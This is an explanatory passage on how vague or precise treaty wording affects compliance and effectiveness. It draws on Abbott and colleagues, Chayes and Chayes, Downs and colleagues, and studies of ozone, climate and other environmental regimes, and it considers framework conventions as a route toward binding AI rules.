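# Vague treaty wording: its effect on compliance and its use as a first step towards binding AI rules

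## What are vague wording, compliance and a framework convention?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Some treaties set exact duties, with a quantity, a date and a list of what the duty covers. Others commit their members to taking "appropriate measures" towards a shared aim and leave the detail to later agreements. A framework convention is a binding treaty of this looser kind, with institutions for adding rules over time. Governments have used framework conventions for the ozone layer, climate change and tobacco, and Singapore has raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI. People disagree about whether the method works, because a loose duty is easy to accept but may be just as easy to ignore.

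### Obligation, precision and delegation

A treaty can be weak in more than one way. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separated three properties of a rule, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Obligation** means that the rule legally binds states. Other states can then judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of international law.
- **Precision** means that the rule states clearly what it requires, allows or forbids.
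- **Delegation** means that states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

A rule can score high on one of these and low on another. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, the first ozone treaty, is binding but vague. Under Article 2, the parties "shall take appropriate measures" against harm from changes to the ozone layer (Centre for International Law copy). The word "shall" creates a legal duty, but the article does not define which measures are appropriate.

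By contrast, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise but not legally binding. Its signatories signalled that it created no legal duties by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. A government that broke it could expect political complaints but not a legal claim.

Delegation matters here because it determines who interprets a vague rule. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but American courts have built up precedent on what it covers. Few treaties have such a court. As Abbott and colleagues point out, vague norms are usually interpreted by the states they govern. The Vienna Convention is typical. Unless the disputing states have accepted arbitration or the International Court of Justice, a dispute ends in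 conciliation, and the conciliators can only recommend a solution.

### Vague, ambiguous and general

The standard example of an uncertain rule comes from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In a 1958 passage reproduced in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

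The penumbra is where the rule is *vague*. Two honest people can disagree about whether the rule covers a bicycle, and both answers are plausible.

*Ambiguity* is a different fault, in which one word has two or more distinct meanings. "Vehicle" can mean a machine for transport or a medium of expression, as in "a vehicle for satire", but the context of a park rule makes it clear that the first is meant. In treaties, a definition usually settles the meaning. "Consumption" in everyday speech means using something up, but the ozone rules define it as production plus imports minus exports.

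*Generality* is how much a rule covers. A rule against "anything with wheels" would be very general, since it covers lorries, prams, roller skates and machines not yet invented, but it would have few borderline cases. A rule against "large bicycles" would be narrow but vague. Treaty wording is often both general and vague, and Abbott and colleagues largely treat the two together as imprecision, so an experiment has to vary them separately to find out which one changes how people read a rule.

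The American legal scholar Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, argued that a rule's application could be uncertain even in its core. He gave the example of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to cover memorials. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Even if that claim is too strong, his example shows that precise rules need some provision for unusual cases.

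### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

*Compliance* is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the cause. *Effectiveness* is the change the rule causes. *Depth* is how far the rule requires people to depart from what they would have done without it. Abbott and colleagues give a driving example in a footnote, credited to Schauer, that helps to distinguish the three. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing. An instruction to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below normal. The last row of the table adds a stricter limit, with invented figures.

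| Rule | Speed without the rule | Speed with the rule | Depth | Effectiveness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 55 mph | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Full |
| "Drive slowly" | 50 | 40 | 10, on the drivers' reading | 10 | Full, on the drivers' reading |
| Limit of 30 mph | 50 | 35 | 20 | 15 | None |

A speed limit that every driver breaks can do more good than one that every driver obeys, if it slows them down more. A high rate of compliance with a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the treaty works. States may comply because the treaty requires little, or for unrelated reasons. For example, a country can meet an emissions limit that its government has forgotten about because a recession closed its factories. Measuring a treaty's effectiveness or depth requires estimating what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

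The example also shows that making a rule more precise does not necessarily make it more demanding. Abbott and colleagues still expect vagueness to weaken most rules that require or prohibit particular conduct, because it lets states interpret the rules in their own favour. They also note that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them.

### How a framework convention works

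The process starts with *signature*. A government that signs shows that it supports the text and may join, but the treaty's main duties do not yet bind it. The Vienna Convention was open for signature for one year from 22 March 1985.

The next step is *ratification*, in which each state approves the treaty through its own domestic procedure and deposits a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. A state that missed the signing period can accede, which has the same effect.

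Enough states must then join the treaty for its *entry into force*. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) required twenty, plus a ninety-day wait, and entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' treaty-series copy. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, concluded in May 1992, required fifty and entered into force on 21 March 1994. Once in force, a convention binds only the states that have ratified it. A state that ratifies later is bound ninety days after it deposits its ratification document.

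After that, the members meet regularly as a *Conference of the Parties*, with one vote for each state. They review the science and one another's reports, and they can add rules in several ways. The method they use determines which states can stay out of a new rule.

| Instrument | What it does | How parties adopt it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Adds a new treaty under the convention | The conference adopts a text; states then ratify it | Only members of the convention that also join the protocol |
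| Amendment | Changes the text of the convention or a protocol | By consensus or, failing that, a three-quarters vote for a convention and usually two-thirds for a protocol | Only the parties that accept it, once enough have done so |
| Annex | Adds lists and technical or administrative detail | By the same vote as an amendment | Every party after six months, except those that object in time |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Changes the limits on chemicals already under control | By consensus or, failing that, two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and other countries | Every party to the protocol, normally after six months |

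A state can therefore belong to a framework convention for decades and refuse every protocol under it. Amendments cause a related problem. If some parties accept one and others do not, the amended and the unamended treaty run side by side, as the UNFCCC's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996) explains. (The UNFCCC here is the secretariat of the climate convention.)

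The adjustment is unusual because it binds even the parties that voted against it and needs no new ratification. The parties can use it to tighten control of a listed chemical, but they must amend the protocol to control a new one, and each state can then decide whether to accept the amendment. The climate convention has no equivalent of the adjustment.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law copy) sets the ozone regime's exact limits and has its own rules on joining. It could enter into force only once at least eleven members had joined who together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, so a few minor users could not bring it into force alone. Except for developing countries with special terms, countries that join later must immediately meet all the control measures that already apply to the founding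 members.

These names follow drafting custom rather than law, and the procedure set out in the text is what matters. According to the UNFCCC note, it makes no difference in treaty law whether governments call an agreement a convention or a protocol. The 1967 refugee "protocol", for instance, is open to states that never joined the 1951 refugee convention.

### Two clauses side by side

In Article 4.2 of the climate convention (United Nations, 1992), industrialised countries made their main promise about their own emissions. Article 2A of the Montreal Protocol limits CFCs, the chlorine-containing chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The comparison uses the third paragraph of Article 2A, as later adjusted.

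| | Climate convention, Article 4.2 | Montreal Protocol, Article 2A, paragraph 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each listed country adopts policies, but they may return to 1990 levels "individually or jointly" | "Each Party" |
| Verb | "shall adopt" policies, "recognizing" that a return to earlier levels would help | "shall ensure" that consumption "does not exceed" a limit |
| How much | "earlier levels"; "1990 levels" appears only after "with the aim of" | "twenty-five per cent" of the 1986 level |
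| When | "by the end of the present decade", within the part that countries only recognise | The year from 1 January 1994 and every year after |
| Of what | Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control | Five CFCs on a list |
| Allowances | Starting points, economic structures, the need for growth, "other individual circumstances" | Extra production of up to ten per cent of the 1986 level, for developing countries' basic needs |

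Article 4.2 is vague partly because some of its terms are imprecise. "Earlier levels" does not specify a year, and "corresponding measures" could mean a carbon tax or an information campaign. The words "recognizing" and "aim" weaken the obligation itself, so although the clause specifies 1990, it does not oblige any country to return to that year's level. The long list of circumstances weakens the obligation further, since at least one of them applies to almost any government.

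The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes the commitment as one to adopt policies and measures "aimed at returning" emissions to earlier levels by 2000. Suppose a country adopted such measures but its emissions still rose by a tenth. Its government could argue that it had complied because the measures had the right aim. A critic could answer that such weak measures did not "demonstrate" that the country was "taking the lead", which the same clause also calls for. The clause is vague because both readings are plausible.

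Part of Article 4.2 is precise. It requires each of these countries to report its policies within six months of the convention's entry into force for that country, a deadline that is easy to check.

Article 2A gets its precision largely from definitions elsewhere in the protocol. A country takes its production of each CFC, adds imports, subtracts exports and multiplies the result by a fixed weight for the damage that the chemical does to ozone. Then it adds up the figures:

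*Consumption = sum over all listed CFCs of weight × (production + imports − exports)*

An imaginary country consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its baseline is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 weighted tonnes, so its limit from 1994 is 350. If it consumes 300 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1994, its total is 380 and it has exceeded its limit by 30 weighted tonnes. Officials from two hostile governments would get the same answer from the same data, which each party must submit every year.

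Even so, Article 2A lets producers exceed their limit to meet "basic domestic needs", a vague phrase that the protocol's list of definitions does not explain. The drafters capped the excess at ten per cent, which limits how much a dispute over the phrase can matter. The article's next paragraph cuts consumption to zero from 1996 but excepts uses that the parties jointly agree are essential. This is one way to handle unusual cases like Fuller's truck, since no state can grant itself an exception.

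Although Article 2A is worded precisely, not every step in it was deep. Its second paragraph allowed 150 per cent of the 1986 level over the eighteen months from July 1991 to December 1992, which amounts to a freeze at the 1986 rate.

Choosing between clauses like these raises two questions. The first is whether loose wording lowers compliance, which is difficult to test because the looser the clause, the harder it is to tell whether a state has complied. The second is whether a loose first treaty leads to stricter rules later, meaning rules that are more binding, more precise or deeper than states would otherwise have accepted.

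## Why might vague wording weaken a treaty, or help it?

Whether clearer wording would improve compliance depends on why governments break treaties, which scholars have debated since the early 1990s. Better drafting should prevent many breaches if most come from honest disagreements about what a treaty requires. If most are deliberate, it makes them easier to spot but does not remove the incentive to commit them.

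### Breach by misunderstanding

In *On Compliance*, the American legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) took the more generous view of governments, assuming that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They admitted that no statistic could prove this. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to see how to turn that record into a compliance rate. They still thought the assumption reasonable, because states choose which treaties to join, usually after long negotiation, and because officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to weigh its pros and cons each time.

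On this view, apparent breaches need an explanation other than defiance. Chayes and Chayes pointed to unclear text, states' lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. Text can be unclear because drafters cannot foresee every case, or because they sometimes cover a disagreement they do foresee with a phrase that each side can read in its own way. A government accused of a breach can then argue that its reading was reasonable, and if the other members accept this, it has not broken the treaty.

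A cold-war dispute over radar stations shows how vague wording can weaken a treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory, facing outward. The Soviets put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. The United States did not react. The Soviets then built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across their own territory. For years they said it was for tracking objects in space, but they eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to remove it.

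The vague word "periphery" caused a real disagreement about the earlier radars, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. It also let the Soviets test how far they could go, and some observers thought that American silence had encouraged them to build at Krasnoyarsk. But the word had a core of settled meaning, in Hart's sense, and a site 700 kilometres inland was too far outside it for the Soviets to defend indefinitely.

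Precise wording can also weaken a treaty, and Chayes and Chayes did not conclude that treaties should be as precise as possible. A detailed list of forbidden acts can imply that everything else is allowed. Precise rules also let governments comply with the wording while evading the purpose. For example, the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, banned import quotas, so when the Nixon administration wanted to protect American steelmakers, its lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily".

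Precise wording also does not help a state that cannot do what the rule requires. The Montreal Protocol quite clearly required its members to report how much CFC they consumed, but four years after governments signed it, only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help.

### Compliance with easy treaties

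In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called this approach the "managerial school" because it treats breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. They agreed that states generally comply with their treaties, but objected that states also choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

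They illustrated the point with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both places, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Counting treaty breaches without considering how much the treaties demand is the same mistake.

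Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties are harder to enforce. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. The deal holds only because a country that cheats can expect the other to abandon the treaty for a while. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. With the values they chose, a 5 per cent cut requires the threat of a two-period breakdown, and even the threat of a permanent breakdown can't support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

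Those figures depend on assumed values, and the argument depends on states being able to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues conceded that it fails if few important treaties offer such gains. The model also does not include vague rules, so it bears on wording only indirectly. A state can only punish a breach it can identify, and a vague rule gives a state that cheats an excuse. If the model is right, vagueness should do little harm in an undemanding treaty, where few states are tempted to cheat, and much more harm in a demanding one.

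Downs and colleagues also looked at cases in which unclear wording was thought to be the problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the great powers' warships but did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which confused the dispute over what Japan was building on its Pacific islands. But ambiguity does not explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about a fifth larger than their governments had announced. Some breaches of the GATT arose from ambiguity, but Downs and colleagues blamed most on domestic industries that wanted protection.

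The history of oil pollution at sea suggests that clear wording is not enough without enforcement. From 1954 to 1978, an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge, and tankers exceeded the limit many times over. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Both rules were precise, but port officials could check a ship's equipment far more easily than its discharges at sea. They could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day.

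Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples and did not present them as typical, so the cases show that states sometimes break clear rules on purpose, but not how often. Treaty texts offer a broader check. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, the political scientist Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 agreements. Only six offered members help with compliance, the remedy the managerial school favours, while 77 provided for punishment.

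This suggests that negotiators worry more about cheating than about incapacity. It does not show that treaties need a written penalty, since two-thirds of the sample had none, including 39 of the 43 environmental agreements. Koremenos argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of the text, though everyone understands that it may follow. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

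### A worked example

Suppose that ten states with equal emissions join a treaty that requires them to "take appropriate measures". All ten adopt some policy or other, so all ten comply, and their emissions fall by 2 per cent on average. Now suppose that the treaty had instead required each state to cut emissions by 30 per cent. Six states do so. The other four cut by only 10 per cent and are in breach. The average cut is

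*(6 × 30% + 4 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 22%*

| | "Take appropriate measures" | "Cut emissions by 30%" |
|---|---|---|
| States that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average cut | 2% | 22% |
| Compliance if judged by the loose rule | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance if judged by the strict rule | 0% | 60% |

The strict treaty has a lower compliance rate than the loose one, 60 per cent against 100, but its average cut is eleven times as large. The two rates are not comparable because they measure behaviour against different standards. The last two rows apply the same standard to both groups. If a 2 per cent cut counts as "appropriate measures", then so does a 10 per cent cut, and the four states that broke the strict rule would have complied with the loose one. No state under the loose treaty came near a 30 per cent cut.

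Comparing average cuts is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose the six states that met the strict target had already planned cuts of 28 per cent, and the other four would have cut by 10 per cent anyway. The strict treaty then caused a cut of only 2 percentage points in six states, or an average of 1.2 points across all ten. If emissions would have risen by 5 per cent without the loose treaty, that treaty caused a change of 7 points and was more effective. This problem is very common with real treaties, because the states that accept strict targets are often those that expect to meet them.

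Chayes and Chayes knew that states could comply with a treaty without the treaty being effective. They noted that members of the whaling convention fully obeyed their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. But they still thought compliance was a fair first approximation to effectiveness. Downs and colleagues disagreed.

### What loose wording can buy

Scholars often call rules that are weak in obligation, precision or delegation "soft law". The term is contested. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues that an agreement either binds its members legally or does not, however weak its wording. The case for loose rules is that they are easier to agree on, because they intrude less on national sovereignty and let governments with different aims sign the same text. Chayes and Chayes note that essential countries sometimes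 reject strict rules because they doubt that they or others could comply. The talks may then produce a looser agreement instead of collapsing, and that agreement may lead countries to take the problem more seriously.

Loose wording can also help when governments know little about the problem. A state that accepts an exact limit today may find in five years that it is ruinous or pointless. A general duty lets the state adjust as evidence comes in. Wording that is general without being especially vague can also cover inventions nobody foresaw. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is only about 350 words long, yet governments applied it to new technologies for decades without amending it.

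However, uncertainty can also be a reason for governments to prefer precise wording. A binding but vague duty may later turn out to mean something a government would never have accepted. A cautious government may feel safer with an exact limit and a fixed date for renegotiating it.

The effect of vague wording depends largely on who gets to fill in the detail. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund gave the Fund's governing board the power to interpret the text. The board used that power to decide whether loans could come with conditions on a country's economic policy, so the members did not have to negotiate an amendment. Raustiala argues that precision is no advantage in itself, because its importance depends on how a treaty reviews its members' conduct, and especially on whether an institution has the job of developing the rules later.

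### How a loose rule can do harm

A weak treaty may be worse than none if it lets governments claim to have dealt with a problem, because voters and campaigners who might have pressed for action then turn to other issues. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states join human rights treaties to please a domestic or foreign audience, with little intention of carrying them out.

Downs and colleagues thought that this kind of consensus had failed in the Mediterranean. Governments there agreed on a plan against marine pollution by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they included no means of enforcing the few targets that remained. Pollution kept rising. The case shows that a loose agreement can fail, but not that the looseness caused the failure, because the same governments might have refused anything stricter and ended up with no plan at all.

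A weak rule can also become hard to replace. If a government's lenient reading goes unchallenged for years, as the Soviet reading of "periphery" did at first, other governments will find it awkward to object later. Governments that benefit from the weak rule can refuse to ratify a stricter one, and may also use the weak rule to oppose rules made elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that hard and soft law often work against each other, and criticise earlier writers for treating them almost exclusively as alternatives or complements.

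Defenders of loose first agreements reply that members can start with light duties and add to them as they gain experience. Chayes and Chayes call this a common solution and give the ozone treaties as an example. Downs and colleagues doubt that it works without stronger enforcement at each step.

### Who writes loosely, and why

Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, offer an explanation for vague treaty wording other than bad faith, using the same sample of 234 agreements. They distinguish between two problems negotiators can face. In a *distribution problem*, states all want an agreement but differ strongly over which one. In a *coordination problem*, they must all settle on exactly the same outcome, because failing to do so could leave some of them worse off than having no agreement.

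A ban on child labour illustrates the first problem without the second. One state may define a child as anyone under 18 and another as anyone under 15. The state with the higher age limit would like the other to raise its limit, but both prefer a ban with different limits to no ban. The negotiators can therefore leave "child" undefined and lose fairly little.

Vague wording can weaken an arms control treaty between superpowers. If a treaty merely required both sides to "reduce ballistic weapons", one could comply by scrapping a handful, and a side that made deep cuts would wish it had never signed. When coffee-exporting countries tried to raise the world price, they had to divide the market, which set them against one another, and keep to an exact total, because one country's extra exports could lower the price for everyone.

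Koremenos and Hong therefore expect loose wording where states disagree over terms but can live with different answers. Their figures give that explanation some support:

| Subject | Agreements | Very or somewhat vague | With a distribution problem | With a coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| Environment | 43 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Human rights | 41 | 39% | 56% | 5% |
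| Security | 47 | 19% | 26% | 45% |

Human rights agreements fit the explanation well. Koremenos and Hong report that these agreements are no longer unusually imprecise once they account for the problems behind each agreement and the number of states involved. Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, draws the same conclusion and treats vagueness as one of several ways states that do want to cooperate give themselves flexibility. Environmental agreements fit the explanation less well, since nearly a third are vague but few involve a marked distribution problem.

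A vague rule lets a strong state interpret its duties in its own favour without openly breaking them, and weaker states may accept this to secure its participation. Vagueness also suits governments that want an international secretariat to work out the details, because a precise mandate would limit the secretariat's discretion.

The founding treaties of 76 international organisations are consistent with both motives. On average, 9.3 per cent of the sentences in each treaty contain at least one of 54 words used to measure vagueness, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "necessary". The share tends to be higher where exactly one major power was among the founders, and where members delegated more authority to the organisation's staff. The number of founding states makes no clear difference in the main analysis, which is surprising if vagueness is mainly a way to get many governments to agree.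 These correlations do not show that power or delegation caused the vague wording.

Counting words also has limits as a measure of vagueness. The short declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations scores zero because it contains none of the 54 words, but it created few formal procedures or duties to be precise about. The Helsinki Final Act has the highest score, 23.4 per cent, though Abbott and colleagues considered it fairly precise.

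### Trading precision for members

States also differ in their ability to carry out what they sign. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) call this ability institutional capacity and build a game-theoretic model around differences in it. Each government knows its own capacity but not that of the others. The governments negotiate over how precise the agreement should be, rather than over a target, with a moderator who represents the interests of the agreement. Each government's representative then proposes a national policy that fits the text, and a decisive figure in domestic politics chooses whether to ratify.

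If the moderator chooses a precise text, national policies move closer to what would be best for everyone, but failures become visible and make the agreement look pointless. A vague text lets each government choose a policy it can manage, but they may all end up complying with a low standard.

In the model, the common claim that vague wording widens membership is true only for some groups of states. A more precise agreement attracts more members when most of the negotiating states have strong institutions, as in talks among rich countries, even if emerging economies of moderate capacity join them. Vaguer wording attracts more members when most states have weak institutions, or when capacity is spread evenly from weak to strong.

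Kassab and Zaki also compared five ozone and climate treaties. The vaguer ones attracted fewer ratifications, and countries that ratified them tended to emit more carbon dioxide. Five treaties are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of their other differences, and carbon dioxide emissions are an odd way to judge the two ozone treaties. Studies of more treaties offer a better test.

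The invented example can show how much extra membership would have to be worth. Suppose only five of the ten states accept the strict rule. Those five again cut emissions by 22 per cent on average and the other five do nothing, so the average across all ten is 11 per cent, which adds up to 110 percentage points of annual cuts over ten years. The alternative is to start with the loose treaty, which all ten join and which yields 2 per cent a year, and later replace it with a strict protocol that brings all ten to 22 per cent.

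If the protocol takes effect after five years, the total is 5 × 2 + 5 × 22 = 120 points, which is better than the strict start. If it takes six years, the total is 6 × 2 + 4 × 22 = 100, which is worse. This comparison favours the loose start because it assumes that every member of the first treaty joins the protocol. If only half joined and the rest went on cutting by 2 per cent, the protocol would have to take effect within the first year for the loose start to do better.

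## Do precise treaties work better across many cases?

Chayes and Chayes and their critics argued largely from cases they had picked to make a point. Other researchers have scored many treaties for how clear or detailed their rules are and compared the scores with results. Most of this work covers environmental treaties, where precise or detailed rules generally go with better results. It is much less certain that the wording causes those results, because states do not choose wording at random.

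### How researchers score precision

Much of the evidence comes from the International Regimes Database, for which experts graded 23 environmental regimes. A regime is a treaty or group of treaties, together with the institutions and practices that have grown up around it. The database's coding manual, the International Regimes Database's *IRD Data Protocol*, asked experts to score each rule from 1 (precise) to 5 (ambiguous) and gave them examples:

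| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precise and easy to interpret | A percentage cut in emissions by a set date, counted from a base year |
| 3 | Medium | The GATT clause that lets a country suspend its obligations if its producers suffer "serious injury" |
| 5 | Ambiguous and indeterminate | A guarantee of "access to appropriate means" for the work of journalists |

The manual also has a scale from "shallow" to "deep", for which experts judged how many rules a regime had and how specific they were, compared with what the problem required. Depth usually means something else, namely how far a treaty asks states to change their behaviour. The manual's example of a very shallow regime is the 1979 Bonn Convention on migratory species, with its few weak rules. The ozone regime became "rather deep" after governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992. A regime can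 score well for having many rules, specific rules or both, so the scale measures something closer to detail than to precision.

### Results for environmental treaties

Böhmelt and Pilster (2010), in *International Environmental Regimes*, tested precision separately from the other two properties that Abbott and colleagues had distinguished. Regimes tended to handle environmental problems better when their rules were "well defined, well understood and clear". Böhmelt and Pilster found no evidence that hard law did better than soft law, or that delegation helped.

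This is the most direct statistical support for precise wording, and it concerns effectiveness rather than compliance. One weakness is that whether a rule is "well understood" depends on its readers as much as its text. Officials who have worked with a successful treaty for twenty years will understand its rules well even if they were poorly drafted, so some of the clarity may be a result of the treaty's success.

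*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) uses the scale for detail instead of the one for precision. It splits the 23 regimes into 92 components, some of which cover the same rules before and after a major change. For each component, it examines two outcomes, which it calls compliance and problem change.

Their "compliance" measure differs slightly from the usual meaning of the word. The variable list for the article, *The International Regimes Database*, shows that they scored each component from 1 to 4 for how well members conformed to the rules, then multiplied that by a score from −1 to 2 for the regime's part in causing that conduct. A regime whose members all obey for unrelated reasons gets 4 × 0 = 0. One with mediocre conformity and a strong causal role gets 2 × 2 = 4, which was enough to put it in the "high compliance" group.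 The 55 mph limit that no driver notices would therefore score zero. The measure mixes compliance and effectiveness, while problem change measures effectiveness alone.

Detailed rules were associated with better scores on both. The table gives the average correlations after Breitmeier and colleagues controlled for other factors one at a time. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

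| Feature of the regime | Correlation with compliance | Correlation with problem change |
|---|---|---|
| Many or specific rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Contribution to knowledge of the problem | 0.28 | 0.22 |

They also ran regressions that controlled for several factors at once and measured detail on a three-step scale. In the first regression that included detail, each step up multiplied the odds of high compliance by about six. If a component with moderately detailed rules had an even chance of high compliance, one with very detailed rules would have a chance of about 86 per cent. However, the estimate comes from only 67 observations, and the margin of error runs from about two times to eighteen. For problem change, each step roughly doubled the odds in most versions and quadrupled them in one.

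The benefit of precision may also level off. When Breitmeier and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that led to poor results, they found shallow rules in every combination where they could have appeared. Very detailed rules appeared much less consistently in the successes. They concluded that avoiding a very low score mattered more than getting a top one. If so, going from almost no specific rules to some helps more than going from many to very many. Framework conventions tend to start at the bottom of this scale. *Zur Problematik kollektiven Handelns* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2011), a later article on collective action in environmental regimes that uses the same database, gives the Vienna Convention and the climate convention as examples of the lowest category.

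Another regression bears on the dispute over whether high compliance is a good sign. With detail and several other factors held constant, components with high compliance contributed less to solving the problem. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this, since rules that require little are easy to obey. But Breitmeier and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of the database, which found that neither this argument nor the managerial school could explain the general pattern of compliance. The comparison between managing breaches and punishing them was also inconclusive in 2011.

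### Water quality in European rivers

All of these results depend on experts' opinions of how well a regime worked. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, instead used a physical outcome, the quality of river water flowing from one European country to another between 1990 and 2007. They compared binding with non-binding agreements, then combined each agreement's legal form with an index of precision and an index of delegation.

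Binding agreements did better in every version of the analysis, and those that were also highly precise and delegated a lot of authority did best. This is good evidence about effectiveness, because water pollution levels don't depend on anyone's opinion of the treaty. It is weaker evidence about wording. The most successful agreements had all three properties at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from precision and how much from, say, a river commission with real powers. European neighbours also share institutions and laws that most treaty members do not.

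Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2017), in *Institutional mechanisms and the consequences of international environmental agreements*, examined 123 agreements in 23 regimes and found that binding agreements were associated with a significant improvement in the environment. This finding on binding form conflicts with the earlier ones. The conflict is not only due to different databases, because Kim's team rescored environmental outcomes from the data that Breitmeier's and Böhmelt's teams had already used.

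| Study | Outcome | Precise or detailed rules | Binding form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmelt and Pilster (2010) | Effectiveness | Better | No clear difference |
| Breitmeier and colleagues | Compliance mixed with effectiveness | Better | No clear difference |
| Breitmeier and colleagues | Effectiveness | Better | Worse |
| Kim and colleagues | Effectiveness | Inflexible rules did worse | Better |
| Köppel and Sprinz | Effectiveness (water quality) | Best if also binding and with high delegation | Better |

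Researchers using closely related data have therefore reached three different conclusions about binding form, depending on how they scored the outcomes and which other factors they included. The result on precision has had fewer separate tests and could also change with these choices, though it has been more consistent so far.

The finding on inflexible rules is consistent with the others, because a rule can be both exact and adjustable, as the Montreal Protocol's limits are. In *Discretion in International Environmental Law*, Grandits (2023) argues from legal analysis rather than statistics that discretion can make a treaty less effective but can also make it more effective, because environmental problems often change faster than treaty texts. A precise limit with a procedure for revising it may provide some of the benefits of both precision and discretion.

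### The laws of war

Wartime is a hard test for a treaty, because each side has strong reasons to cheat and no court can stop it in time. When armies do show restraint, reciprocity is often the reason. One side treats its prisoners decently so that the other will do the same, and may retaliate if the other does not.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, studied compliance with the laws of war, including how far each side's conduct followed the other's. This reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

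The effect of clear rules also depended on ratification. According to a passage that Koremenos and Hong quote, legal clarity affected reciprocity when at least one side had not ratified the treaty. The passage does not give the size of the effect, but the result was statistically significant at the 0.001 level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When both sides had ratified, clarity had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly opposite to the expected direction.

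This result does not fit well with the usual argument for precision. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the research, describes Morrow's own theory that precise rules help warring states by making clear which acts are forbidden and how far the other side may go in response. That ought to help states that are both bound by the treaty at least as much as states that are not. One possible explanation is that clarity and ratification are substitutes. Two enemies need a common standard to hold each other to, and either a joint commitment or an unmistakable rule may provide it. If this is right, clear wording helps most where the legal commitment is missing or one-sided. It would be risky to apply the result to pollution or trade, where a state harmed by a breach often cannot respond in kind.

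### Precision or ease of checking?

The oil tanker rules, which Downs and colleagues used to argue against the managerial school, allow a comparison within one regime. Compliance was poor with the limit on discharges at sea but almost perfect with the later rule requiring separate ballast tanks, even though the industry and most of the governments were the same.

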